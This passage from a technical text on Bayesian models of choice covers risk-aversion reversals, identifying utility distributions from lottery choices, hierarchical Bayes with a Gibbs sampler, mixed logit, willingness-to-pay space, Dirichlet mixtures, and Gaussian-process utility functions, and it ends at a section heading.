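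Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, prove that this remedy can't be complete. They call it a reversal when the more risk-averse of two people chooses the safer option less often. For any two people with different power utilities, some gambles produce a reversal, whatever noise distribution each person has.

In their example, Anne has r = 0.8 and Bob has r = 0.3, and the variance of Anne's noise is half that of Bob's. A probit model predicts the following choices:

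| Choice | Anne takes the sure payment | Bob takes the sure payment |
|---|---|---|
| 14 for sure, or an even chance of 6 or 22 | 64% | 63% |
| 42 for sure, or an even chance of 18 or 66 | 68% | 77% |

The second row has the same gambles with the prizes tripled. Multiplying the prizes by k multiplies Anne's utility differences by k^0.2 and Bob's by k^0.7. Bob's differences grow faster, so his choices become consistent faster, and he plays safe more often than Anne once the prizes are about 16% larger than in the first row. An analyst who saw only the tripled prizes and compared how often each person played safe would conclude that Bob was more cautious.

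The proof for other noise distributions has three steps:

1. Multiply the prizes until Bob's utility difference is as many times larger than Anne's as we like.
2. Replace the riskier gamble with a lottery that usually gives the safer option and only occasionally gives the riskier one. This shrinks both utility differences by the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same.
3. Keep shrinking them. Close to zero, any smooth noise distribution is almost a straight line, so each person's choice probability is one half plus a constant times the utility difference. If the ratio from the first step is large enough, it outweighs any difference between the two constants.

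Letting each person's noise vary from menu to menu doesn't prevent reversals either, as long as similar menus have similar noise. Sung and Wincelberg prove that, in general, reversals are unavoidable exactly when the less risk-averse person's u″ divided by the more risk-averse person's u″ has no upper limit. Here u″ is the second derivative of the utility function, which measures how sharply the function bends. For Anne and Bob the ratio is 0.375√x, which grows without limit as x increases.

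By this condition, if no prize exceeds 100, the ratio can't exceed 3.75, and there are no reversals as long as the standard deviation of Anne's noise is at most 27% of Bob's. In the example it is 71%. So a data set with modest prizes may contain no reversals, but the theorem is a reason to distrust predictions for stakes well above those in the data.

Sung and Wincelberg recommend utility functions that keep the ratio bounded. One option is to take a weighted average of two power functions, one more risk-averse than the other, and estimate the weight for each person. Another is to give everyone the same power but add a different constant to the prizes for each person, as if they differed in background wealth. With either option, reversals can still occur if the more cautious person's choices are very noisy, but the utility function no longer makes them inevitable.

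This result doesn't conflict much with Keffert and Schweizer's defence of additive noise. Anne and Bob are choosing between a sure payment and a gamble, and for such choices even the weaker standard requires the more cautious person to choose the sure payment more often if the noise is the same for both. The disagreement is over exponential utility, under which adding the same amount to every prize never changes which gamble is better. Keffert and Schweizer show that adding noise to certainty equivalents meets their standard in this case. Sung and Wincelberg still find reversals, but when the noise is the same for everyone, these can arise only in pairs where the premium doesn't rise steadily with risk aversion, and Keffert and Schweizer don't regard those pairs as a fair test.

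Sung and Wincelberg cite a 2017 experiment by David Bruner, which found that more risk-averse people were less likely to choose the riskier of two gambles with the same average payment. This favours models in which more cautious people choose the safer gamble more consistently, though one experiment can't show that this pattern holds at all stakes.

### Mistakes that no attitude to risk explains

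Random-parameter models have their own serious weakness, which is that they cannot explain the choice of a dominated option. Suppose someone can have either 10 for sure or an even chance of 10 or 20. The gamble is at least as good whatever happens, so it has the higher expected utility for every value of r, and the model gives the sure payment a probability of zero. If the person takes the sure payment even once, the likelihood is zero for every distribution of r, and the posterior is undefined.

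In the Missouri experiment, 41 of the 141 participants made such a choice at least once. If the analyst allows only positive values of r, the model rules out even more choices. For example, nobody could prefer an even chance of 5 or 15 to a sure 10, since both pay 10 on average.

The usual solution, which Apesteguia and Ballester also suggest, is to add a tremble. With a small probability e, the person ignores their preferences and picks at random. In the choice between a sure 10 and an even chance of 5 or 20, the probability of the sure payment becomes

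(1 − e) × P(r > 1) + e/2

The tremble also keeps a single odd choice from having too much influence. If r has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, then without trembles the person would take the gamble about three times in 100,000, so one such choice would be strong evidence that the mean is lower. With trembles on 2% of choices, they would take it about 1% of the time.

But trembles are equally common however much is at stake, so the model predicts that someone will take 10 instead of 10.01 as often as they will take 10 instead of 1,000. Additive noise handles this better, which is one reason Keffert and Schweizer see a use for both kinds of model. They got fairly similar Danish estimates from the premium model and the random-parameter model, but they expect bigger differences when gambles have more than two outcomes or menus have more than two options.

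Sung and Wincelberg give an example with three options in which a random parameter also produces strange behaviour. Apart from outcomes with probabilities of about 1 in 100,000, the options are 20 for sure, an even chance of 19 or 23, and an even chance of 17 or 27. Bob, who is less risk-averse than Anne, always picks the middle option. Anne is so risk-averse that the tiny probabilities matter to her, including the first option's 1 in 100,000 chance of paying only 10. The third option never pays less than 17. She usually picks the middle option too, but she picks the first on her least cautious draws of the parameter and the third on her most cautious ones, each about 4% of the time. An equal mixture of the first and third options is riskier than the middle one, so her overall outcome is slightly riskier than Bob's, even though all her draws are more cautious than any of his. The example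 is contrived, but it shows that the guarantee for pairs doesn't extend to larger menus.

### How lotteries reveal the distribution of utilities

The models so far use a single number to describe each person's attitude to risk. Gul and Pesendorfer's uniqueness theorem covers the much more general case in which people may have any expected utility preferences. After Fishburn's example, it may seem surprising that choices between lotteries can reveal so much.

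Suppose the prizes are $0, $10, $20 and $30. We can set the utility of $0 to 0 and that of $30 to 1, which leaves two unknowns for each person, v for $10 and w for $20. Compare these two populations:

| | Half of the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | v = 0.2, w = 0.6 | v = 0.4, w = 0.8 |
| Population 2 | v = 0.2, w = 0.8 | v = 0.4, w = 0.6 |

Questions about one middle prize at a time, such as whether people prefer $10 for sure or a 30% chance of $30, reveal the separate distributions of v and w. These distributions are the same in both populations. As in Fishburn's example, the populations differ only in which values of v occur with which values of w.

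A lottery can include both prizes in one question, however. Offer people a choice between a lottery that gives each prize a probability of 25% and one with these probabilities:

| $0 | $10 | $20 | $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5% | 30% | 30% | 20.5% |

Moving to the second lottery changes expected utility by 0.05v + 0.05w − 0.045, so people prefer it if v + w is more than 0.9. In population 1, the sum is 0.8 for half of the people and 1.2 for the rest, so half prefer the second lottery. In population 2, the sum is 1 for everyone, so they all do.

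*On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* turns this idea into a short proof, which differs from Gul and Pesendorfer's original one. For four prizes, it goes as follows:

1. Fix one lottery that gives every prize a positive probability.
2. Offer it against a nearby lottery in which the probability of $10 is higher by a small multiple of a, that of $20 by the same multiple of b, and that of $30 lower by the same multiple of t. The probability of $0 makes up the difference. Any of the three changes can also go the other way.
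3. People stay with the original lottery exactly when av + bw is less than t. The share who do so is therefore the probability that av + bw falls below t.
4. Repeat this for every t to get the full distribution of av + bw, and then for every a and b.
5. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the distributions of all such weighted sums determine the joint distribution of v and w.

The last step resembles a CT scan, which reconstructs a slice of the body from X-rays taken at every angle. The proof needs only choices from pairs that all share one lottery, but it requires infinitely many pairs and exact choice probabilities. With a limited number of menus, the answer can still depend on the prior.

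It also assumes that all the randomness comes from preferences. In step 3, the share of people who stay with the original lottery doesn't depend on how close the two lotteries are. If there were additive noise as well, moving the lotteries closer together would push every choice towards 50–50, and an analyst who ignored this would recover the wrong distribution. Trembles do less harm if their rate is the same for every menu, because the analyst can work out the rate from choices between a lottery and a plainly worse one, then correct for it.

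### Beyond expected utility

The Allais paradox suggests that some people don't maximise expected utility, although noise complicates the evidence. Can choices still determine the distribution of preferences if the model allows for such people?

Under disappointment aversion, which Faruk Gul proposed in 1991, a person gives extra weight to outcomes that are worse than the lottery as a whole. Each disappointing outcome counts 1 + β times, where β is zero for someone who maximises expected utility. Suppose someone values money in proportion to its amount and has β = 1. For an even chance of 5 or 20, the 5 counts twice, so the gamble is worth (20 + 2 × 5)/3 = 10. An expected utility maximiser with relative risk aversion r = 1 would also be indifferent between this gamble and a sure 10, but because each extra unit of money adds less utility, not because the 5 gets extra weight.

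*On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* proves that choices from enough menus nevertheless determine the joint distribution of the utilities and β. The proof starts from lotteries that mix only the best and second-best prizes. The best prize is then the only outcome that isn't disappointing, so β affects how people trade it off against the other prizes, but not how they trade those off against each other. Changing the mix changes how much β matters, which again reveals the distributions of enough weighted averages to recover the joint distribution.

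Expected utility is the special case with β = 0, so the theorem implies that if random expected utility fits the choices exactly, no population with disappointment-averse members could have produced them. An exact fit doesn't rule out every alternative theory. In a 2020 paper, Lin constructed a population in which nobody maximises expected utility, yet random expected utility fits its choices exactly. The people in that example disagree about which prizes are better, so the example is less of a concern when the prizes are amounts of money.

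Weighted expected utility, a 1983 theory by Soo Hong Chew, gives each prize a weight as well as a utility. A lottery's value is the average utility of its prizes, with each probability multiplied by its prize's weight and the results rescaled to sum to one. If people always prefer better chances of more money, their choices determine the distribution of these preferences when there are three prizes, but not when there are four or more.

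With three prizes, each person has two unknowns, and the choices reveal the distribution of every weighted average of them. With four prizes, each person has four unknowns, and the choices no longer reveal enough combinations to determine their joint distribution. The 2026 paper shows how to move some of the probability in a smooth distribution of preferences without changing the choices from any menu. Part of any posterior for the weights would therefore come from the prior.

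Uniqueness can fail with only three prizes in the broader class of betweenness preferences, in which a person who is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. The counterexample applies Fishburn's swap to lotteries. It takes two people who agree about which lotteries are exactly as good as the middle prize and exchanges their preferences among all the lotteries worse than that prize.

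The number of unknowns can't fully explain these failures. Jay Lu proved uniqueness in 2021 for a model in which people don't know the probabilities and judge each option by the worst case among a set of beliefs. No finite list of numbers can describe all such sets, yet the choices still determine the distribution of these sets. Nobody has yet found a general rule for which theories have this property.

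## Estimating the utilities of many people together

Surveys and shop records usually contain a few choices from each of many people. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, Liu and Zhang (2026) report ten to twenty choices per person in surveys and a few dozen in purchase records. They study 98 shoppers who repeatedly chose among four brands of yogurt. Each shopper has five unknown coefficients: one for price, one for newspaper advertising, and three brand constants, since the fourth can be set to zero. Liu and Zhang keep each shopper's last three purchases for testing predictions, so for someone with five purchases, they have only two to estimate five coefficients from.

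Estimating each shopper's coefficients separately is unreliable when each has made few choices, and anyone who always buys the same brand would get infinite estimates. Giving all shoppers the same coefficients avoids this but ignores the differences between them. A hierarchical model is a compromise. It estimates how tastes vary in the population from everyone's choices, then uses that distribution as the prior for each person.

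### Three levels

The standard model, known as hierarchical Bayes, has three levels:

1. **Choices.** Person i's utility for option x is β_i1 f_1(x) + β_i2 f_2(x) + …, where f_1(x), f_2(x) and so on are the option's features, such as its price, and the β's are the person's coefficients. Given these utilities, choices follow a logit.
2. **People.** Each person's list of coefficients β_i comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The matrix records how much each coefficient varies between people and which coefficients tend to be high together.
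3. **Population.** The analyst doesn't know μ and Σ either, so they have priors too.

For the yogurt shoppers, μ contains five numbers and Σ contains 15 separate variances and covariances. All 98 shoppers help to estimate them.

### How far a person is pulled towards the mean

Take the simplest case, in which everyone chooses between x and y and the only unknown for each person is the utility difference d. Suppose d has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the population. The posterior for each person then peaks at these values:

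| Choices of x | Estimate from the person's choices alone | Estimate with the population prior |
|---|---|---|
| 2 out of 4 | 0 | 1.04 |
| 20 out of 40 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 4 out of 4 | infinite | 2.35 |
| 40 out of 40 | infinite | 3.35 |

The first two people split their choices evenly, but the one with four choices moves about halfway to the population mean and the one with 40 hardly moves. Statisticians call this pull shrinkage. If each person's own estimate had a normal error, the result would be exactly a weighted average:

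(1 − B) × own estimate + B × population mean, where B = 1 / (1 + τ²I)

τ² is the variance of tastes in the population, and I, the information in the person's choices, is one over the squared standard error of the estimate from those choices alone. Liu and Zhang give the version for several coefficients. The formula is approximate for a logit. If a person splits n choices evenly, I = n/4, so B is 1/2 for four choices and 1/11 for 40, which gives estimates of 1.00 and 0.18.

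Shrinkage improves accuracy on average but not for everyone. Suppose each person's own estimate has a standard error of 1, so B is 1/2. Shrinking cuts the average squared error across the population from 1 to 0.5. But for a person whose true value is two standard deviations from the mean, it raises the expected squared error from 1 to 1.25.

### One cycle of the sampler

The analyst doesn't know the population mean and variance in advance, so a Gibbs sampler estimates them along with everyone's utilities. Suppose there are five people, and the current values are μ = 2 and τ² = 1. One cycle goes as follows:

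1. **Update each person.** Draw each person's d from its posterior given their choices, with a normal prior of mean 2 and variance 1. This is the same step as for one person, with the population distribution as the prior. Suppose the draws are 0.5, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.5.
2. **Update the mean.** Treat the five draws as if they were data. With a flat prior on μ, draw a new μ from a normal distribution centred on their average, 2.0, with variance τ²/5 = 0.2. Suppose it comes out at 2.2.
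3. **Update the spread.** Add up the squared distances of the five draws from 2.2, which gives 5.2. A common type of prior for τ² acts like a few extra people. If it counts as three people with a squared distance of 1 each, the total is 8.2. Divide this by a random draw from a chi-squared distribution with 5 + 3 = 8 degrees of freedom. If that draw is 8, the new τ² is about 1.03.

The next cycle starts from step 1 with the new values. If there are several coefficients, step 3 draws a covariance matrix, usually from an inverse Wishart distribution, which generalises the chi-squared calculation. When menus have more than two options, many samplers propose new coefficients for a person in step 1 and then accept or reject them.

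Steps 2 and 3 never look at the choices directly. Information from one person's choices reaches another person only through μ and τ².

### One person, the average person and the spread

The sampler produces posteriors for individuals, for the population mean and for the spread of tastes, and these can differ greatly in precision. Suppose people make ten choices each between x and y, and the utility difference has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in the population. The posterior standard deviations are roughly:

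| Unknown quantity | With 1,000 people | With 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| One person's utility difference | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mean of the population | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Standard deviation of tastes | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Recruiting more people barely improves the first row. Once the analyst knows the population distribution, they can learn where a person falls within it only from more of that person's choices.

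People's posterior means vary less than their tastes do, so plotting the means as the distribution of tastes is a mistake, though a common one. In this example the means have a standard deviation of only about 0.8 because of shrinkage. The rest of the spread is in the uncertainty that remains about each person's tastes. Taking one random draw from each person's posterior, instead of its mean, would restore that spread.

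Estimating the spread usually requires repeated choices, because noise and differences in taste can't be told apart from one answer per person. Asking the same question twice helps a lot. If everyone chooses x with probability 0.7 each time, 58% of people will give the same answer both times. If instead 70% of people always choose x and the rest always choose y, everyone will give the same answer both times.

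### The mixed logit

Averaging the logit probabilities over the population distribution gives the mixed logit:

P_A(x) = the average, over coefficients β drawn from the population, of the logit probability of choosing x from A

This average need not satisfy independence from irrelevant alternatives, even though each person's choices do. Suppose half of the people get 10 more units of utility from a pony than from a bicycle, and the other half get 10 fewer. If everyone is offered a pony and two identical bicycles, half will choose the pony and a quarter will choose each bicycle, a split that the plain logit failed to predict.

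In 2000 Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train proved that a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes. The earlier example of three rankings of coffee, tea and juice illustrates the idea. If each type of person has utilities of 20, 10 and 0 for their first, second and third choices, the Gumbel noise almost never reverses differences that large. A mixed logit with these three types in the right proportions therefore reproduces the original choice probabilities almost exactly.

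But the proof doesn't help the analyst find the right mixture. Vij and Krueger (2017) point out in *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* that Train himself called it an "existence proof only". There may also be more than one right mixture. If each of four options has its own utility, a mixed logit can approximate either of Fishburn's two populations, which make identical choices from every menu.

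### What changing features can reveal

Changing the features of the options is more informative than changing the menu alone. Escanciano (2020), in *Irregular Identification of Structural Models with Nonparametric Unobserved Heterogeneity*, credits Jeremy Fox and colleagues with proving in 2012 that choices can identify the distribution of coefficients in a mixed logit without assuming anything about its shape.

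A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose people choose x over y according to a logit with utility difference 1 + βz, where z is x's advantage on some feature and β varies between people. The analyst can vary z continuously and observe the share of people choosing x. At z = 0, the first derivative of that share with respect to z is proportional to the mean of β, the second to the mean of β², and so on for higher powers. If β is bounded, these means determine the distribution of β.

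In practice nobody can measure the tenth derivative of a choice probability. Compare two populations:

- In the first, β is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so half of the people dislike the feature.
- In the second, two thirds of the people don't care about the feature, a sixth have β = 1.73 and a sixth have β = −1.73, so only a sixth dislike it.

The means of β, β², β³, β⁴ and β⁵ are the same in the two populations. When z = 1, 69.7% of the first population and 69.8% of the second choose x, and the gap is even smaller when z is closer to zero. Telling the two populations apart reliably would take roughly a million people, each choosing once at z = 1.

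Escanciano proves that this difficulty is built into the model. At the usual rate of estimation, four times as much data halves the error. Estimating the share of people with β below some cutoff at this rate requires a way to score choices so that, apart from a constant, the average score is 1 for people below the cutoff and 0 for people above it. But logit probabilities change smoothly with β, so the average score does too and can't jump at the cutoff. The same argument applies to quantiles, such as the median taste. The choices identify these quantities, but only "irregularly", so estimates of them improve more slowly than usual as the data grows.

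Here the prior's influence eventually fades, unlike with the suburban commuters, where part of the uncertainty never disappears. But the prior's influence can remain large in samples that would be big enough for most other purposes.

Assuming a normal distribution restores the usual rate but can give the wrong answer. An analyst who assumed normality when studying the second population would conclude, with great confidence, that half the people dislike the feature. Escanciano recommends flexible distributions that become more detailed as the data grow, and a method for reducing the resulting instability.

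### Differences in taste or in scale

Even someone with a lot of data can confuse differences in taste with differences in scale. Consider three travellers whose utilities depend on the cost and duration of a trip:

| Traveller | Utility per extra £1 | Utility per extra minute | Probability of paying £1 to save 10 minutes | Value of a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.5 | −0.1 | 62% | £0.20 |
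| Second | −1 | −0.2 | 73% | £0.20 |
| Third | −0.5 | −0.2 | 82% | £0.40 |

The second traveller's coefficients are twice the first's, and as before, choices can't show whether the reason is stronger preferences or less noise. Either way, the difference between 62% and 73% doesn't mean that the second traveller values time more highly. The third traveller does differ from the first in taste, because no change of scale turns one pair of coefficients into the other.

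Willingness to pay avoids the problem because it is a ratio. Dividing the utility of a minute by the utility of a pound cancels the scale, giving £0.20 per minute for both of the first two travellers. But this ratio doesn't make utilities comparable between people, since a pound may matter more to a poorer person.

Differences in scale between people make all of a person's coefficients larger or smaller together. A model with a full covariance matrix can represent this as correlation between the coefficients. If the model treats the coefficients as independent, differences in noise may look like differences in what people value.

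### Two ways to write the same utilities

Analysts can estimate willingness to pay in two ways. In "preference space", they give cost and time a coefficient each:

u = −c × cost − t × time

They then compute the value of time as w = t/c. In "willingness-to-pay space", they make w a parameter of the model:

u = −c × (cost + w × time)

If everyone has the same coefficients, the preference-space and willingness-to-pay-space formulas are the same model, and maximum likelihood gives the same fit, value of time and standard error. The two are also equivalent for a population made up of a few classes, each with its own coefficients, unless some class ignores cost, which would make its w infinite. But many applied papers treat them as rival models. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, lists four studies that found a better fit in preference space and four that found the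 opposite.

Differences arise when coefficients vary continuously and the analyst chooses convenient distributions for them. Suppose both coefficients are lognormal, which keeps them positive, and consider people who are twice as sensitive to cost as the median person. If c and t are independent, the median value of time among these people is half that of the population. If c and w are independent, their median value of time is the same as everyone else's, but their median sensitivity to time is twice as high. Both independence assumptions are substantive, although they look neutral. Hess proves that the differences disappear for lognormal coefficients if the analyst estimates all the correlations. A better fit in one space therefore shows that the distribution used there suits the data better, not that the space itself is better.

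Even when the two formulas have the same likelihood, switching between them while keeping the same default priors can change the posterior, because independent normal priors on c and t imply a strange prior for their ratio. In willingness-to-pay space, an analyst can put a sensible prior directly on an amount of money. Hess credits this advantage for the gains that Garrett Sonnier and colleagues found in a 2007 Bayesian comparison.

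Ratios cause their own problems when c can be close to zero. If c is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, about 2% of people would prefer to pay more, and others would have a value of time in the hundreds of pounds. The mean of the ratio doesn't exist, so the average over posterior draws never converges, but medians still work.

The parameter w also doesn't always equal the willingness to pay. Suppose an analyst thinks richer people care less about money, and so lets c in the second formula vary with income. Income then multiplies the whole bracket and cancels from the ratio, so rich and poor people value time equally in the model. To let income affect the value of time through sensitivity to cost, the analyst has to attach it to the cost term inside the bracket. If utility depends on the logarithm of cost, the value of time changes with the price of the trip. In an example from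 Hess, a minute is worth 0.20 on a trip costing 10, but a saving of 30 minutes is worth 8.2, not 30 × 0.20 = 6.

### Normal populations and mixtures

A normal distribution of tastes makes steps 2 and 3 of the sampler easy, but it is symmetric, has a single peak, and always includes some people with coefficients of the wrong sign. A lognormal distribution gives everyone's coefficient the same sign, but its thick tails imply that a few people have enormous coefficients.

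A finite mixture divides the population into groups. In the simplest version, the latent class model, everyone in a group has the same coefficients. In other versions, the coefficients within each group follow that group's own normal distribution. With enough groups, either kind can approximate almost any distribution of coefficients. Vij and Krueger report that most latent class models have only three or four groups, because larger models are hard to estimate. In 2008 Train avoided this difficulty by fixing a grid of possible coefficients in advance and estimating only the share of people at each point. He could estimate the shares for 233,280 points in about half an hour, but the results depended heavily on where he put the grid.

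A Dirichlet-process mixture doesn't fix the number of groups. Its prior works like a rule for assigning people to groups one at a time. After i people have been assigned, the next person joins an existing group of size n with probability n/(i + α) and starts a new group with probability α/(i + α). If there are groups of 12 and 8 people and α = 2, the next person has a 55% chance of joining the first group, a 36% chance of joining the second and a 9% chance of starting a third. The sampler multiplies these probabilities by how well each group's coefficients explain the person's choices, so someone who makes unusual choices is more likely to start a new group.

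Watanabe, Choudhury and Hess (2026), in *Online Bayesian Inference for a Dirichlet Process Mixture of Binary Logit Models*, adapt this prior to data that arrive continuously, for example from a travel app. Their groups consist of single choices instead of people, so one traveller's trips can belong to several groups. The algorithm keeps 1,000 complete guesses about the groups and their coefficients:

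1. When a new choice arrives, each guess assigns it to a group and gains or loses weight according to how probable it made the choice.
2. The algorithm updates the coefficients using running totals, with the same Pólya-Gamma method as for one person.
3. If a few guesses come to hold most of the weight, it copies the good ones, drops the bad ones, and reconsiders how the copies assigned earlier choices.

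Watanabe and colleagues tested it on 20 simulated data sets of 3,000 choices each. Processing one data set took about 57 seconds on a laptop, and the results were close to those of an ordinary sampler that used all the data at once. Both methods found about 28 groups, although the simulated tastes came from three overlapping, continuous distributions. The groups are therefore best seen as components of a smooth distribution rather than as distinct kinds of people.

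Predictive accuracy was a poor guide to whether the algorithm had found the right distribution of tastes. Without the reconsideration in step 3, the estimated distribution was about four times as far from the ordinary sampler's, but the average log score for predicting new choices fell only from −0.6798 to −0.6800. Even the ordinary sampler didn't fully recover the true distribution's two peaks from 3,000 choices, which is what one would expect from Escanciano's result. By contrast, a coefficient that was the same for every choice, with a true value of −0.50, had an average posterior mean of −0.52.

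### Sixteen choices of camera

In *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested how much a learned population distribution helps in practice. They used a survey in which each person made 16 choices among digital cameras with different brands, features and prices, with the option of choosing none. They estimated preferences from up to 12 of the choices and predicted the last four.

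Their method relies on the fact that if the prior matches the population, the average of everyone's posteriors equals the prior. So one can start with a rough prior, compute everyone's posterior, use the average of these as the new prior, and repeat. In the earlier example, where the choice probability was either 0.8 or 0.5, someone who chose x eight times out of ten had an 87% probability of being the 0.8 type under even prior odds. If this probability averages 70% over all respondents, the new prior is 70%, and the same person's probability rises to 94%.

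This approach is called empirical Bayes. Unlike hierarchical Bayes, it treats the estimated population distribution as if it were known exactly. Shen and colleagues also used a neural network, trained on simulated choices, to approximate each person's posterior.

With few choices per person, separate estimates for each individual predicted poorly, and the best method was a fixed, broad prior that used no data from other respondents. The prior learned from other respondents predicted best only with 9 to 12 choices per person. This is surprising, since sharing information should help most when individuals provide little of it. Shen and colleagues explain that the method needs enough choices from each person to estimate the population distribution. The method also ignores uncertainty about that distribution, which may hurt most when the uncertainty is large, so the result doesn't show that full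 hierarchical Bayes, which accounts for this uncertainty, would do as badly.

### Yogurt and pretrained models

Liu and Zhang compared several versions of hierarchical Bayes with TabPFN, a neural network for predicting missing entries in tables. Its developers trained it on millions of artificial data sets, so its predictions are roughly those of a Bayesian whose prior covers the kinds of patterns in them. Its training did not include the yogurt data. Liu and Zhang gave it the shoppers' earlier purchases as examples and had it predict each shopper's last three purchases.

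| Method | Typical probability given to the brand bought | Brand predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with the same coefficients for everyone | 32% | 47.6% |
| Hierarchical Bayes, normal population | 48% | 74.5% |
| Hierarchical Bayes, finite mixture of normals | 48% | 73.5% |
| Hierarchical Bayes, Dirichlet process | 48% | 73.5% |
| TabPFN, without knowing who bought what | 33% | 48.3% |
| TabPFN, knowing who bought what | 52% | 77.2% |

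By far the largest improvement comes from letting shoppers differ. Without their identities, TabPFN was hardly better than the simple logit.

TabPFN's lead over hierarchical Bayes is much less secure. TabPFN made 227 correct predictions out of 294, and hierarchical Bayes made 219. Liu and Zhang tried 37 versions of TabPFN, and the table shows the one that did best on these same purchases, which favours TabPFN. Five of the 98 shoppers account for about 91% of the difference in log-likelihood. Hierarchical Bayes predicted better for the 31 shoppers with five to ten purchases and the 13 with more than 40, while TabPFN did better for the 54 in between.

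Liu and Zhang suggest that the normal prior pulls unusual shoppers too far towards the mean. If that were the main problem, the more flexible mixtures should have helped, but they did slightly worse than the normal. 98 shoppers may be too few to estimate a more complicated population distribution.

TabPFN was also much faster, taking 4.4 seconds compared with about 70. But it doesn't provide coefficients or posterior draws, so an analyst would still need a utility model to estimate how much more a shopper would pay for a favourite brand.

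## Treating utility as an unknown function

The models of yogurt and travel use a formula for utility, and the analyst estimates its coefficients. A formula can be too rigid. If the only feature is room temperature and utility is a coefficient times temperature, someone who prefers 20°C to 16°C must like 30°C even more. A squared term would allow one ideal temperature, but a person who exercises, works and relaxes at home may have three. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe putting a prior on the whole utility function instead and letting the choices determine its shape.

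### A prior over functions

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It gives the utilities of any finite list of options a joint normal distribution. To define one, the analyst chooses a mean function, which gives the expected utility of each option before the analyst observes any choices, and a covariance function k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between u(x) and u(x′). Analysts usually set the mean to zero everywhere, since any other constant would imply the same utility differences.

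The most common covariance function is the squared exponential:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

Here s is the prior standard deviation of each utility, and the length-scale ℓ controls how quickly utility can change with temperature. Suppose s is 1, in the units of the usual probit, and ℓ is 2 degrees. The utilities of two temperatures then have a correlation of 0.88 if they are one degree apart, 0.61 at two degrees, 0.14 at four and 0.01 at six. An analyst who learns the utility of 20°C therefore also learns a lot about the utility of 19°C, but almost nothing about the utility of 28°C.

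The usual linear formula is a special case, because independent normal priors on its coefficients give a Gaussian process with a different covariance function k. An analyst can therefore switch from linear to curved utility by changing only k.

### Why the posterior is not Gaussian

Let D be u(20) − u(16), the advantage of 20°C over 16°C. Its prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 2 × (1 − 0.135) = 1.73. If the person chooses 20°C once, the probit likelihood is Φ(D), and the posterior density is proportional to

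exp(−D² / (2 × 1.73)) × Φ(D)

The posterior is skewed to the right rather than normal. The factor Φ(D) nearly rules out large negative differences but hardly affects large positive ones, because Φ(2) and Φ(3) are both close to one.

Laplace's approximation, the normal approximation used earlier for the logit, matches the posterior's peak and curvature. Here it is centred on 0.71, while the true posterior mean is 0.84, and it gives a 76% probability that D is positive, compared with the exact figure of 79%.

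With many choices, the posterior is what Benavoli and Azzimonti call a skew Gaussian process. One can sample from it by extending the data augmentation method for a single utility difference:

1. Draw a noisy utility difference for every recorded choice, all from one joint normal distribution, subject to each having the sign that matches the choice.
2. Given those differences, draw the utilities of any options of interest from a normal distribution.

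The first step is the hard one because a random draw will almost never satisfy dozens of sign conditions at once. Benavoli and Azzimonti use a sampler that starts from a point satisfying them all, draws a second point without restrictions, and runs an ellipse through both. It then calculates which parts of the ellipse satisfy the conditions and picks a random point on those parts, so it never rejects a draw. For large data sets, analysts usually use faster normal approximations, because the computing time for exact calculations grows with the cube of the number of choices.

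Another approach is to skip utility and train a classifier to predict which of two options a person will choose. Benavoli and Azzimonti compared the two approaches on simulated choices between combinations of temperature and humidity. The utility model predicted 95% of new choices correctly, compared with 86% for a Gaussian process classifier and 85% for a small neural network. When the training data contained "x over y" and "y over z", the utility model always predicted x over z, while the classifiers did so 94% of the time. The simulated person did have a utility function, so the comparison favours the model that assumes one.

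### Uncertainty away from the compared options

Suppose the person chooses 20°C over 16°C eight times in ten, and the analyst has no other data. D then has a posterior mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.43. For any other temperature z, the prior says how the advantage of 20°C over z varies with D and how much variation is left over once D is fixed. Combining the two gives:

| Temperature z | Prior standard deviation of u(20) − u(z) | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
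|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 1.41 | 0.45 | 1.22 |
| 14°C | 1.41 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| 16°C | 1.32 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 18°C | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| 22°C | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| 24°C | 1.32 | 0.33 | 1.21 |

The ten choices cut the uncertainty about 16°C by two thirds but barely change it for 22°C or 24°C. The posterior mean for 24°C is positive only because 20°C has done well, though there is no evidence that 24°C would do the same. The probability that 20°C is better than 24°C is just 61%.

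Benavoli and Azzimonti give a larger example, in which a fictional person with three favourite temperatures compares pairs of whole degrees between 10 and 25. After 19 comparisons, none involving 18°C, it is still unclear from the model whether the person prefers 20°C to 18°C. After 40, the answer is practically certain, although the person has never compared those two directly. That certainty depends on the assumption that the utility function is smooth, as well as on the person's answers. The results were similar when some of the answers were mistakes.

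### Plot differences, not levels

Plotting the estimated utility function with a 95% band can mislead readers about which option is better. In the example with ten choices, the posterior probability that 20°C is better than 16°C is 97%, but the band would run from −1.14 to 1.93 at 20°C and from −1.93 to 1.14 at 16°C. These ranges overlap so much that a reader would conclude the data provide no evidence about which temperature is better.

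The bands are wide because they include uncertainty about the common level of the two utilities, which choices can't reveal. With unlimited choices between the two temperatures, the standard deviation of D would shrink to zero, but the standard deviation of u(20) would never fall below 0.75, which comes entirely from the prior. The height of the curve far from the data is also uninformative, because it returns to zero there as a result of the analyst setting the prior mean to zero.

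A better plot shows each option's utility minus that of one reference option, such as the current thermostat setting. The uncertainty band then has zero width at the reference, and its width elsewhere depends on the choice of reference. To judge whether 20°C is preferred to 18°C, the analyst should report the posterior for the difference between their utilities, as Benavoli and Azzimonti do alongside their curves.

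### What the covariance function assumes

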